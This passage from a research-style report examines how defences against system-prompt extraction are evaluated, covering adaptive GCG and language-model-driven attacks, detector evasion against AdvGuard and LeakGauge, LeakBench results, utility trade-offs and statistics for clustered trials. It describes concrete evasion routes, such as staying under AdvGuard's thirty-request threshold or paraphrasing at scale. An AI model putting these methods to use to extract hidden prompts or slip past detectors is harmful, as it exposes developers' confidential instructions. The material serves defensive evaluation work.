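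These attacks were response-adaptive, but it is less clear whether they count as optimised against AdvGuard. A search whose requests must pass through a detector is pushed somewhat towards evading it. However, Nayan and colleagues used the attacks' default settings and did not deliberately try to exploit AdvGuard's design.

AdvGuard's design suggests some ways attackers could adapt. It classifies a group of linked requests in its graph only once the group contains thirty. Until then, only the first check, which examines each request by itself, protects the prompt. In different tests, this check caught between 69% and nearly 100% of attack requests.

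An attacker could therefore get 29 linked requests to the model before the graph has any effect. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 44%. Requests with sufficiently different wording would not be linked, so the attacker could send more. PLeak and LeakAgent normally succeed so often that 29 attempts would probably have produced more leaks than the researchers saw. Either the first check must have stopped most of their requests, or AdvGuard had already blocked the session when the scoring took place.

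Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and highly varied wording may evade detection. They also discuss attackers who paraphrase systematically or use several identities, but did not test either tactic. They argue that both would require more queries and make it harder for attackers to combine what they learn. That is true of using several identities, but a language model can write hundreds of paraphrases for very little money, so the extra effort may not deter attackers from paraphrasing.

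### LeakGauge against attacks that know it

LeakGauge, the detector in *The Model's Tell* (August 2026), adds a short sentence after the user's request, such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt". This sentence is a more natural continuation after an extraction request than after an unrelated question. A very small neural network converts the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentence's tokens into a risk score, so the model does not have to write anything.

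The researchers attacked LeakGauge with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that uses a model's internal calculations to choose tokens that push it towards a desired output. For each extraction request, GCG optimised twenty extra tokens over 300 steps. In the detector-unaware test, the tokens were optimised only to make the model reproduce the prompt, while in the detector-aware tests they were also optimised to lower the risk score.

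They repeated the test with a second detector that used a differently worded sentence, and a request was blocked if either detector flagged it. An attack succeeded if the output contained at least half of the prompt's words in order.

| Detectors the attacker optimised against | Detectors in use | Leaks before detection | Leaks caught | Attacks that leaked undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First | 46.9% | 78.2% | 10.2% |
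| First | First | 29.9% | 8.0% | 27.5% |
| First | Both | 29.9% | 97.6% | 0.7% |
| Both | Both | 24.0% | 75.5% | 5.9% |

Optimising the attack against the detector reduced leaks before detection from 46.9% to 29.9%. But the detector missed nearly all of these leaks, so 2.7 times as many attacks succeeded overall. A developer who tested only attacks that ignored the detector would have greatly overestimated the protection.

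The second detector helped most when the attacker did not know about it. The attacker's success rate was then 0.7%, but it rose to 5.9% once the attacker optimised against both detectors. That is still lower than the 10.2% that the unaware attacker achieved against one detector, so adding the second was an improvement. However, the second detector cannot reduce the number of harmless requests that the system blocks, and may increase it.

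*The Model's Tell* warns that these results do not show robustness against attackers who are unrestricted or who adapt repeatedly. The 5.9% is an average over attacks. If ten attacks on the same prompt each had an independent 5.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 46%. A longer search might also raise the 5.9%, since avoiding two detectors is harder than avoiding one and the search was given the same 300 steps.

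The test was harsh in other respects. The attacker had the weights of both the model and the detectors, and the search rewarded reproducing the actual hidden prompt, which a real attacker would not have.

### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

The best-known evidence for adaptive testing comes from research on other threats. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

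The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In all four, the attacker proposes attempts, scores the results and uses the best to guide the next round. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The researchers consider gradient-based attacks the least reliable. GCG, the attack in the LeakGauge results, is gradient-based, so a text-based search might do better.

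None of the twelve defences was tested against prompt leakage, so the 90% figure is not direct evidence about the garden shop's prompt. But the lesson about method is more general, because no evaluation can prove that a defence is robust. When testers fail to break a defence, the value of that result depends on how hard they tried.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests leakage more directly. Its attacker, a language model that learned from responses over hundreds of rounds, tried to extract secrets embedded in the application. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked answers before users saw them, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is strong evidence for filtering secrets with a fixed form, such as passwords, but weaker evidence for filtering rules like the garden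 shop's discount, which the assistant can reword.

*Just Ask* (2026) instead gave the defender advance knowledge of the attacks, adding a full list of attack types, with instructions for recognising them, to the system prompts of four leading models. The similarity between the extracted text and the true prompt fell by 18.4% on average, from 0.719 to 0.587. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by only 6.0%, and on Claude Opus 4.5 the similarity was slightly higher with the instruction than without it. Some of the remaining 0.587 may reflect shared subject matter, but the list of attacks did not stop the extraction.

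### An attacker who cannot check the answer

The attack loop needs a score, which is difficult to produce for prompt leakage. A jailbreak attacker can read the answer and see whether it contains the forbidden content, but, as Yang and colleagues point out, an attacker trying to extract a prompt does not know the target text and so cannot tell directly how close an answer is.

For example, the garden assistant might say in one reply that it recommends summer bulbs first, and in another that it recommends the spring catalogue first. Both look like real instructions. An automated search that built on the first reply would move away from the true prompt.

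Attackers do have some indirect evidence. They can repeat a request to see whether the same text comes back, as in the 1,200-application study. They can also test specific predictions, so if a reply mentions a discount for customers who ask twice, the attacker can ask twice. Or they can run the whole extracted prompt on another model and compare its answers with the garden assistant's, which is more work but covers more rules. These checks can confirm a good guess, but they are slower and less precise than the feedback from a jailbreak.

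### AREA and its three attackers

Yang and colleagues designed their adaptive tests of AREA around this problem. AREA itself builds on their finding that, in successful attacks, the model pays much more attention to the attacker's request than to the defensive instruction, starting with the first token of the answer. AREA's soft prompt therefore comes directly after the defensive instruction. The developer optimises it to minimise

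*λ*ₜ*L*ₜ + *λ*_b*L*_b + *λ*ᵤ*L*ᵤ

*L*ₜ = −log(*A*_def / *A*_user)

*A*_def and *A*_user are the average attention from the answer's first token to the defensive instruction and to the user's message. This notation leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. *L*_b is low when the model answers extraction requests with a fixed refusal. *L*_u is low when ordinary answers stay close to those from the undefended application. The three *λ* values balance these aims. Training uses only 200 ordinary questions and 20 extraction requests.

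The first adaptive test used knowledge of the defence but no feedback. GPT-5.4 wrote thirty requests of each of four kinds, including requests that resemble the defensive instruction and requests that tell the model not to begin with its usual refusal. On Llama-3.1, the judge's average leakage ratings for the four kinds ranged from 6.09 to 7.54 out of 10 without a defence and from 1.00 to 1.34 with AREA.

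In a separate test using GCG, the attacker had the model's weights and knew how AREA works, but had to optimise on a stand-in prompt. The average rating was 2.39 with AREA and 8.02 without it. AREA's average in the ordinary tests was 1.40, so its distance from a perfect score of 1 more than tripled, though Yang and colleagues describe the increase as slight.

The three remaining attackers use a language model to improve their requests. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-4.1 reads the most successful earlier requests and their replies, then writes five new requests. The attackers differ in how they identify successful requests.

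The first attacker practises on ten known system prompts, called surrogate prompts, where it can measure leakage exactly. It then sends the best requests to ten unseen targets. The practice prompts eventually leaked almost completely, but the targets protected by AREA leaked far less than undefended ones. How reassuring this is depends on whether AREA also protected the practice prompts, which is unclear from the written description. If it did, the search found a way past AREA that didn't work on other prompts. If it did not, the search had no chance to learn how to beat AREA. A stronger attacker would then train AREA on the practice prompts first, which would not require access to the real application because the method is public.

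The second attacker sees the target's replies but doesn't know any of the true prompts. Of the three attackers, this one is the most realistic model of somebody attacking an unfamiliar application. A judge model rates from 0 to 10 how much each reply looks like leaked instructions. Leakage under AREA rose slightly over the rounds but stayed well below the undefended level. Replies with higher ratings did not always contain more of the true prompt.

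The third test uses the same requests as the second. After the attack has generated them, the tester compares the replies with the true prompt and picks the one that leaked most. This was the hardest test. Similarity under AREA rose to about 0.67 after 90 rounds, or 450 requests, mostly through paraphrased leaks.

Yang and colleagues found that they could undo much of this damage by lowering *λ*ᵤ, the weight on preserving ordinary answers, though this made the model somewhat less useful. But they chose the new values after seeing the attack's results, so a fair test of the adjusted defence would use new target prompts and give the attacker another 100 rounds.

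### Whether the best leak should count

Yang and colleagues call the third test an upper bound and stress that no real attacker could carry it out. A defender could reasonably object to reporting its result as a failure, because some of the 450 replies may resemble the prompt by luck, and an attacker who cannot recognise the best one gains little from it. Testers can at least measure the effect of luck, using the best of 450 replies from an application with a different hidden prompt as the baseline.

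The objection about recognition is less convincing, because the attacker holds all 450 replies and does not have to choose one. A person reading them might notice that several mention cats and two mention customers who persist, and a few ordinary questions would then confirm the discount rule. Disclosing a user's private prompt is already harmful, so in that case the attacker may not need to confirm anything.

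The 0.67 is the most that any one reply in this pool revealed, so it is also not a true upper bound, and a different search could reveal more. The search generated requests without using the true prompt, so it still followed the judge's imperfect ratings. An attacker with better feedback would have written better requests. Scoring only the best single reply also misses what an attacker could learn by combining several.

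The figure from the third test is therefore the better one to report in support of a claim that the hidden prompt stays hidden, together with the lucky-guess baseline and the number of requests. The result from using only visible responses should appear beside it, as an estimate of what an attacker would pick out without help. A developer has the true prompt, so can go further than Yang and colleagues did and use the true leakage score in every round of the search while the defence is running. No outsider could run that attack, but a defence that withstands it does not rely on attackers being unable to tell a good leak from a bad one.

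## Comparing defences at equal usefulness and equal attack effort

The garden shop could have its assistant answer every message with "Sorry, I can't help with that." No request would extract the prompt, however it was worded, and inversion would fail because every answer would be the same. But the assistant would be useless. Judged by leakage scores alone, this defence would rank above every serious one, so a fair comparison has to include utility, meaning how well the defended application still does its normal job.

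### Measuring utility

The most direct measure of usefulness is response quality. A judge model takes the system prompt, an ordinary question and the answer, and scores from 1 to 10 how well the answer follows the prompt and helps the user. Yang et al. and Jiang et al. both use ratings of this kind.

Consistency measures how closely an answer matches the one the undefended application gives. Yang and colleagues average five ratings, for accuracy, completeness, tone, sentiment and meaning. Because tone and sentiment make up two of the five, a garden assistant that recommends the wrong plant in its usual friendly tone might get 2 for accuracy, completeness and meaning but 9 for tone and sentiment, and average 4.8. Consistency also needs a baseline, because even an undefended model will often word its answer differently when asked the same question twice, so a harmless defence is unlikely to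 score 10.

The false refusal rate is the share of ordinary questions that the application refuses. These refusals may lower an average quality rating only slightly. If answers normally score 7.5 and a defence replaces one in twenty with a refusal rated 1, the average falls by only about 0.3.

The ordinary questions should include some that look like attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested prompt injection detectors on 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. ProtectAI v2 rejected 53.9% of the prompts, but only 23.8% after the researchers removed those words. LakeraGuard rejected 58.5% with the words and 47.7% without them, compared with only 9.1% of a more general set of safe prompts. The researchers attribute the 49-point gap between the general set and the original 113 prompts to the words. But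 removing the words lowered LakeraGuard's rejection rate by only 11 points, so something else about the 113 prompts must explain most of the gap.

The same study put two harmless questions in each message. On a general-knowledge test, Llama-3 with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. A tester who sent one question at a time would have missed this difference.

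Even a low false refusal rate can affect many customers. In one test by Nayan and colleagues that mixed several kinds of attack into ordinary conversations, AdvGuard caught 98% of attack requests and wrongly flagged 3.4% of harmless ones. One request in ten was an attack, so about a quarter of the flagged requests were harmless. If only one in a thousand were an attack, which might be more realistic for a garden shop, about 97% of the flagged requests would come from ordinary customers.

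### Matching the level of utility

Many defences have a setting that trades protection for utility. To compare them fairly, the tester can choose a minimum utility *u* and find the setting *θ* at which each defence leaks least without falling below it:

*L*\*(*u*) = the smallest *L*(*θ*) for which *U*(*θ*) ≥ *u*

Repeating this for several values of *u* gives a curve for each defence. One defence may do better when the developer can accept some loss of quality, and another when the answers must stay almost unchanged.

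Jiang and colleagues trace part of such a curve for PromptKeeper. They vary the share of leaks it may miss from 1% to 50%, and find that allowing more misses makes the answers follow the prompt better but mildly weakens protection. They also plot the results with no defence and with no system prompt, which show how much utility and protection there is to gain or lose. PSM's search requires a minimum utility, but Jawad and Brunel report utility only for PSM, so their results do not show whether the other defences were more or less useful.

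If a defence has no adjustable setting, the tester can compare it with another defence that has about the same utility. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) allows such a comparison for AI agents that handle personal data. Its own defence, FlowSeal, completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, while a simpler defence completed 75.9% but leaked far more. Their utility differs by only 3.5 points, so it is reasonable to compare their leakage. Another defence completed only 25.1%, so a low leakage rate for it would have meant much less.

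### LeakBench

LeakBench, which Yang and colleagues built for their 2026 study, measures both leakage and utility. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections, with about 100 ordinary questions for each. It also has a separate set of 200 attack requests for each of three models, taken from online security communities, earlier papers and the automated attack PLeak. Because these sets differ, the results are better suited to comparing defences on one model than to comparing models.

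The researchers tested seven existing defences, their own defence, AREA, and a defensive instruction alone. GPT-4.1 rated leakage and utility from 1 to 10, and an embedding model measured the similarity between the outputs and the true prompt. The table shows the results on Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better in the first two numeric columns, and higher is better in the last two.

| Defence | Leakage rating | Similarity | Response quality | Consistency |
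|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on quoting | 7.09 | 0.75 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 0.72 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Defensive instruction | 6.14 | 0.68 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 0.72 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 0.61 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 0.13 | 7.13 | 6.87 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 0.16 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 0.14 | 4.36 | 5.58 |

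The defences that only add text, such as the instruction that limits quoting, keep the answers useful but leak a lot. The two that replace the prompt with vectors leak very little but make the answers much worse.

In the table, random insertion and AREA have the same response quality, 7.13, and their consistency scores differ by 0.01. Random insertion has a leakage rating of 6.02 and AREA has 1.40, so AREA is clearly the better of the two on these attacks.

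AREA and SysVec are harder to compare. SysVec has a slightly lower leakage rating, but its response quality is almost three points lower. AREA can also trade response quality for protection by lowering the weight it puts on preserving ordinary answers. A matched test would lower that weight until the two defences had equal response quality, then compare leakage. AREA might well leak less than SysVec at that point, but the published results do not show this.

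On the other two models, the defences that add text again kept most of their usefulness but leaked heavily. PromptKeeper prevented leaks much better, with ratings of 2.58 on Llama-2 and 2.53 on Mistral, but its response quality fell to 3.99 and 4.45. The researchers could not run PromptObfuscation on Mistral because that model lacks the fixed markers the method needs to insert its vectors.

### Why PromptKeeper replaces ordinary answers

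PromptKeeper flags an answer if the model gave its words unusually high probability. Yang and colleagues attribute its low utility to the many open-ended questions in LeakBench. PromptKeeper relies on the average log-probability of ordinary answers staying within a fairly narrow range. Open-ended questions widen that range, so more ordinary answers fall in the same range as leaks.

In the earlier invented example, clean answers had an average log-probability of −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A test set to miss 5% of leaks flags everything above about −0.36, which includes 1.7% of the clean answers. If clean answers to customers' questions vary twice as much, the same cutoff flags about 14% of them.

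Each false alarm also makes the answer worse, not just slower, because the replacement answer comes from a dummy prompt that contains only general instructions. The garden assistant's new answer might give sensible advice about roses, but it would ignore the spring catalogue and the three-sentence limit, so the judge would mark it down.

This explanation does not account for the leakage rating of 5.85 on Llama-3.1. A detector that flags too many answers should at least stop leaks. Poor results on both measures suggest that PromptKeeper could not separate leaks from ordinary answers on this model, or that its settings did not suit the test.

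### The combined score and other weightings

Yang and colleagues combine the four measures into one trade-off score. They first put each on a scale from 0 to 1, then average the two for protection, *E*, and the two for utility, *U*:

*E* = ½ × [(10 − leakage rating)/9 + (1 − similarity)]

*U* = ½ × [(response quality − 1)/9 + (consistency − 1)/9]

Trade-off score = 2*EU* / (*E* + *U*)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. An assistant that refuses everything might have *E* = 1 and *U* = 0. Its harmonic mean would be 0, but its ordinary average would be 0.50, slightly better than the 0.48 in the table above for both PromptKeeper and the limit on quoting.

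The formula gives protection and utility equal weight, but a developer may care more about one of them. With a weight *w* on protection, the score becomes

1 / [*w*/*E* + (1 − *w*)/*U*]

The next table applies this formula to the Llama-3.1 results with three different weights.

| Defence | Equal weights | 75% protection | 75% utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AREA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| PromptObfuscation | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
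| SysVec | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Repeated prefix | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Defensive instruction | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Random insertion | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Fake prompt | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Limit on quoting | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

AREA stays first with all three weightings, also on Llama-2 and Mistral. The order below it is less stable. When utility has 75% of the weight, PromptObfuscation falls from second to sixth and SysVec from third to seventh, behind a meaningless prefix and a plain instruction. SysVec overtakes AREA only if protection has more than about 98% of the weight on Llama-3.1, or 84% on Llama-2.

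A strict limit on one score can change which defence ranks first more easily than reweighting the scores can. If a developer will not accept an average leakage rating above 1.2, AREA is ruled out on Llama-3.1, and PromptObfuscation has the better response quality of the two remaining defences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AREA's advantage may vary with how the scores are combined.

### The missing score without a defence

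The main LeakBench results do not include a response quality score for the undefended application, so AREA's score of 7.13 could reflect a large loss or hardly any. The defensive instruction scored 7.64, and one added instruction probably changes ordinary answers very little, so AREA's loss may be about half a point. That is a guess, and the researchers could have measured the undefended score with the same questions and judge.

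The trade-off formula uses 1 as the bottom of the quality scale, so it counts quality that the model would have had without any system prompt. Llama-3 scored 3.49 with no system prompt in Cao and colleagues' tests, because a model can answer many questions sensibly without one. SysVec scored 4.36 in LeakBench, not far above 3.49. The prompts and questions were different, but the figures suggest that SysVec kept rather little of what these prompts contribute.

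### Equal effort for every defence

Cao and colleagues, however, found that SysVec barely reduced quality when they fitted each vector on questions written for that vector's application. Yang and colleagues say that LeakBench's more complicated prompts are hard to learn from a limited set of examples. That may be true, but the choice of examples probably also matters.

They trained PromptObfuscation on TruthfulQA, a collection of general questions about common misconceptions, as its designers had done in a case study. AREA's ordinary training questions came from the same collection. Sharing this data favours AREA, because AREA keeps the original prompt and doesn't have to learn its contents. A method that replaces the garden shop's prompt has to learn from its training examples that the assistant recommends spring plants, and questions about popular myths would rarely show this. A fairer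 test would train each replacement on ordinary questions for its own application and score it on different ones.

Unequal tuning also makes comparisons less fair. Yang and colleagues studied how AREA's results change with its loss weights and the amount of training data, but ran the rivals with published or default settings, without searching for ones that suited the new prompts. The rivals did use more computing time than AREA on Llama-3.1, where fitting one prompt took about 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation, 30 for SysVec and 9 for AREA.

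Nayan and colleagues likewise ran two existing detectors, PromptGuard 2 and LLM Guard, "without tuning or retraining", whereas AdvGuard's classifiers were trained on examples of prompt extraction. On requests from the attack LeakAgent, PromptGuard caught about 35% and AdvGuard at least 94%. This comparison is useful to a developer choosing a ready-made product, but it does not show that AdvGuard's design is better, because PromptGuard might have caught far more after training on the same examples.

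### Fair attacks, fresh data and current models

A set of attacks can favour a defence by leaving out those the defence cannot stop. LeakBench's requests all try to make the model disclose its prompt, and none of its tests uses inversion, which reconstructs the prompt from ordinary answers. AREA's training keeps those answers close to the undefended application's, so it probably does little against inversion. Jiang and colleagues tested inversion with output2prompt. On Llama-3.1, the reconstructed prompts had an average similarity to the true ones of 90.9 out of 100 without a defence, 89.0 with a defensive instruction and 85.0 with PromptKeeper. When there was no system prompt, the score was 83.0. PromptKeeper therefore removed about three quarters of the similarity above that baseline, a benefit that LeakBench does not measure.

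The training and test data should also be separate. AREA's 20 training requests came from a set released with a paper by Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, and LeakBench's attacks include a method from that paper. Yang and colleagues kept the training set small to limit the overlap, but some test requests may still resemble the training ones. Jawad and Brunel kept their test requests out of PSM's optimisation, but they don't say whether they did the same with the ordinary questions that measure utility. They may therefore have used the same questions to help select PSM's shields and to score them.

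Each defence also has to face attackers with the same knowledge and access. Yang and colleagues tested AREA with GCG and with requests aimed at AREA's weaknesses, but they compared it only with an undefended application, so these tests can't rank it against other defences. All three trained defences faced the same attacker in a search that used only visible replies. PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked less than AREA, but AREA had a better trade-off score than either because its answers were more useful.

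Some defences also need access to the model that a developer may not have. SysVec has to change the model's internal calculations, which the researchers could not do in the agent software they used for a case study, so they left it out. They could run PromptObfuscation there after converting its vectors into ordinary text. AREA preserved the behaviour of all three agents they tested, while PromptObfuscation preserved that of the agent with a short personality prompt but not that of the agent with many rules or the agent that looked up documents.

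LeakBench's main models are small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and dated (the oldest, Llama-2, came out in 2023). Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on four larger or newer models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and AREA still had the best trade-off. Its utility improved with model size, perhaps because larger models are better at following the original prompt and the defence together.

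*Just Ask* tests newer commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and finds that a full list of known attacks protected the prompt better than a simple instruction did. It does not report how either defence affected ordinary answers. A long list of attacks could lead a model to treat harmless questions as attacks, so the list may have reduced usefulness as well as leakage.

### Who designed the test

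Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were also proposing a defence:

| Test by | Their own defence | Did it win? | Utility of the rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | AREA | Yes on the trade-off score, but the vector defences often leaked less | Reported |
| Jiang and colleagues | PromptKeeper | Yes, on both leakage and the trade-off | Reported |
| Jawad and Brunel | PSM | Mostly, though a five-word filter leaked slightly less in a few cases | Not reported |
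| Nayan and colleagues | AdvGuard | Yes on detection, but PromptKeeper usually leaked slightly less | False alarms for detectors only |

A defence that wins its designers' own test has an advantage that may disappear in other tests. This advantage can arise without cheating, because researchers design both the defence and the test for the problem they consider important, and they know their own method's settings best.

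PromptKeeper's results vary widely between tests. In its designers' test on Llama-3.1, attackers learned almost nothing more than they would have with no prompt to steal. Nayan and colleagues also found very few leaks, using other models and stricter definitions of a leak. In LeakBench, on the same Llama-3.1 model, PromptKeeper leaked about as much as a meaningless prefix and made the answers considerably worse. The attacks, prompts and metrics all differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. Running the designers' prompts and attacks through LeakBench's installation of PromptKeeper would show whether its settings caused the poor results.

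## How many prompts, rewordings and repeats a result needs

Some of the differences between defences, and between two tests of the same defence, come from chance. On Llama-3.1, SysVec has a LeakBench leakage rating of 1.11 and PromptObfuscation has 1.12. Yang and colleagues publish no intervals around their averages, so readers can't tell how large a gap must be before chance is an unlikely explanation.

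If the garden shop reran its whole test with fresh material, the leak rate would change for five reasons: different hidden prompts, different requests, different rewordings of those requests, randomness in the model's answers, and mistakes by the judge.

Repeating each request reduces only the variation that comes from the model's random choices. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of an average score over *n* questions as

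(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

*V* is the variance between questions in their true success rates, *W* is the average variance between answers to the same question, and *K* is the number of repeats. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two repeats lower the variance by a third and four lower it by half, but more repeats can never lower it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 instead, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase *V*.

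### Why 10,000 attempts are not 10,000 trials

LeakBench sends 200 attack requests to each of 50 hidden prompts, which makes 10,000 attempts per model. But leaks tend to cluster by prompt, so each further attempt on the same prompt adds less information than an attempt on a new one. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per prompt. The within-prompt correlation *ρ* is 1 if attempts on the same prompt always have the same outcome, and 0 if their outcomes are no more alike than those of attempts on different prompts. With *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 attempts give about as much information as 478 independent trials. For a leak rate of 10%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is then 2.7 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all the attempts were independent.

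Sending more requests per prompt hardly helps. Raising the number to 400 increases the effective number of trials only from 478 to 489, and no number of requests can raise it above 50/0.1 = 500. Doubling the number of prompts instead raises it to 957.

Even 478 independent trials is too high an estimate if the results are meant to apply to new requests, because the test uses the same 200 requests on every prompt. Suppose differences between prompts account for 10% of the variance in outcomes and differences between original requests account for 5%. With 200 unrelated requests, the test gives about as much information as 428 independent trials. If the 200 are twenty rewordings of each of ten originals, that falls to about 141.

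The value of 0.1 is only an assumption. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured *ρ* in two tests of other abilities and found about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project and 0.74 for mathematics problems made from the same template. Scores on a hundred problems had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, compared with 2.7 points when they came from a hundred. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the ten-template tests contained the true score only 51% of the time. Rewordings of one extraction request resemble problems made from one template, so their correlation could be well above 0.1.

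*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents break EU law, shows how to analyse results from reworded prompts. Its 600 requests are variations of 60 originals, so it treats the requests from each original as one cluster when calculating intervals.

Clusters also matter when the tester divides material between development and testing. Qiu at first split the material by template and found that most of the original questions behind the development templates were also behind test templates. In a leak test, all rewordings of a request should be on the same side of the split, as should all versions of a hidden prompt. *The Model's Tell* sets aside 30% of its hidden prompts and 30% of its attack templates. Its strictest test combines the held-out prompts with the held-out templates, so the detector has seen neither.

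### What zero leaks proves

If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

No leaks in 50 trials is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%, and no leaks in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. The usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors is useless here because its width is zero when there are no leaks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. With no leaks in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). *NetInjectBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that manage computer networks, found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios and uses the Wilson interval to report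 a rate of up to 1.58%. The method behind the 6% and 1% figures would give 1.2% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side, so a report should say which method it uses.

If nothing leaks, it is hard to account for clustering because the results contain no information about the correlation *ρ*. The tester can avoid this problem by counting prompts instead of attempts. If none of 50 prompts leaks in response to any of 200 requests, up to 6% of similar prompts could still leak in response to at least one of those requests. This limit holds for any correlation, provided the 50 prompts are a random sample of the prompts that the claim covers.

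A clean result also means little if the attack would have failed anyway. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely an attack is to fail against a weak defence and a strong one. If an attack campaign would break a weak defence 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, a single failure cuts the odds that the defence is weak by a factor of nine. Fixed requests that succeed in 0.1% of attempts against a weak defence and 0.05% against a strong one would have to fail about 4,400 times to provide the same evidence. The tester therefore has to show that the same requests extract the prompts when there is no defence.

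### Comparing original and reworded requests

To find out whether rewording weakens a defence, the tester should send both versions to the same hidden prompts. Differences between prompts then largely cancel out. In this invented example, each of 200 prompts receives one original request and one paraphrase of it:

| | Paraphrase leaks | Paraphrase does not leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original leaks | 6 | 4 |
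| Original does not leak | 16 | 174 |

The leak rate rises from 5% to 11%. McNemar's test uses only the 20 prompts where the outcomes differ. If rewording made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to leak only in its original form or only when reworded, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 16 would occur about 1.2% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 2.6%.

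McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is no longer true if each prompt has several. The tester can then calculate an interval by resampling whole prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test contained, at random and with replacement, and keep all the attempts on each.
2. Calculate the difference in leak rates between the two versions.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

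The method is less reliable with few prompts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) simulated a similar problem with about 30 texts from each person. With fewer than 20 people, the 95% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Resampling the texts within each chosen person, and adding an invented person with one success and one failure, brought this close to 95%. The invented addition also prevents a zero-width interval when nothing leaks.

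Testing many kinds of rewording makes a false finding more likely. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of misleading information in prompts, names two main comparisons and gives each a 97.5% interval, which keeps the total chance of error at 5%. It labels everything else exploratory. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates intervals and corrected comparisons from a table with one row per test item.

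### Correcting for a judge's errors

A judge's false alarms matter most when real leaks are rare. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction from medical screening:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. If the judge flags 90% of leaks, passes 97% of clean answers and gives a leak rate of 5%, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%.

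The tester estimates both error rates from answers that people have labelled. If the 97% comes from 100 clean answers, that estimate alone adds a margin of error of about 3.8 percentage points to the corrected rate, however many attempts the test includes. With 1,000 clean answers, the margin is about 1.2 points. For a defence that rarely leaks, the tester should therefore focus most of the labelling effort on clean answers.

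Using the same judge error rates for the defended and undefended applications can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison of two models on biology questions that applied error rates measured on one model to both. The corrected result pointed to the wrong model with high confidence. For one of the models, the judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to little more than 1, which makes the correction's denominator tiny and magnifies every error.

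The correction does not fix results that count a prompt as leaked if any of many attempts appears to leak it. A judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of fifty clean answers 78% of the time, so people need to read the flagged answers before the tester counts the prompt as leaked.

### A complete evaluation of an invented defence

Suppose a company offers the garden shop a filter called Hedge, in which a small language model reads every answer and blocks it if it reveals part of the hidden prompt in any wording. Hedge and all its results are invented. The tester writes down this plan before starting:

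| Part of the plan | Choice (invented) |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Attackers use the public chat, know how Hedge works and can practise on a copy. They do not know the hidden prompt. The test does not cover inversion. |
| Hidden prompts | 160 from different applications: 40 for tuning Hedge, 20 for the attacker's practice and 100 for the test |
| Requests | 10 originals, of kinds that Hedge's developers did not use for tuning. Each has one form that demands the exact text and one that demands a restatement. |
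| Perturbations | Requests: synonyms and random swaps with about 30% of words changed, and a paraphrase. Hidden prompt: the same content in labelled fields. |
| Repeats | 3 of each fixed request |
| Attack budget | Up to 50 adaptive requests per hidden prompt |
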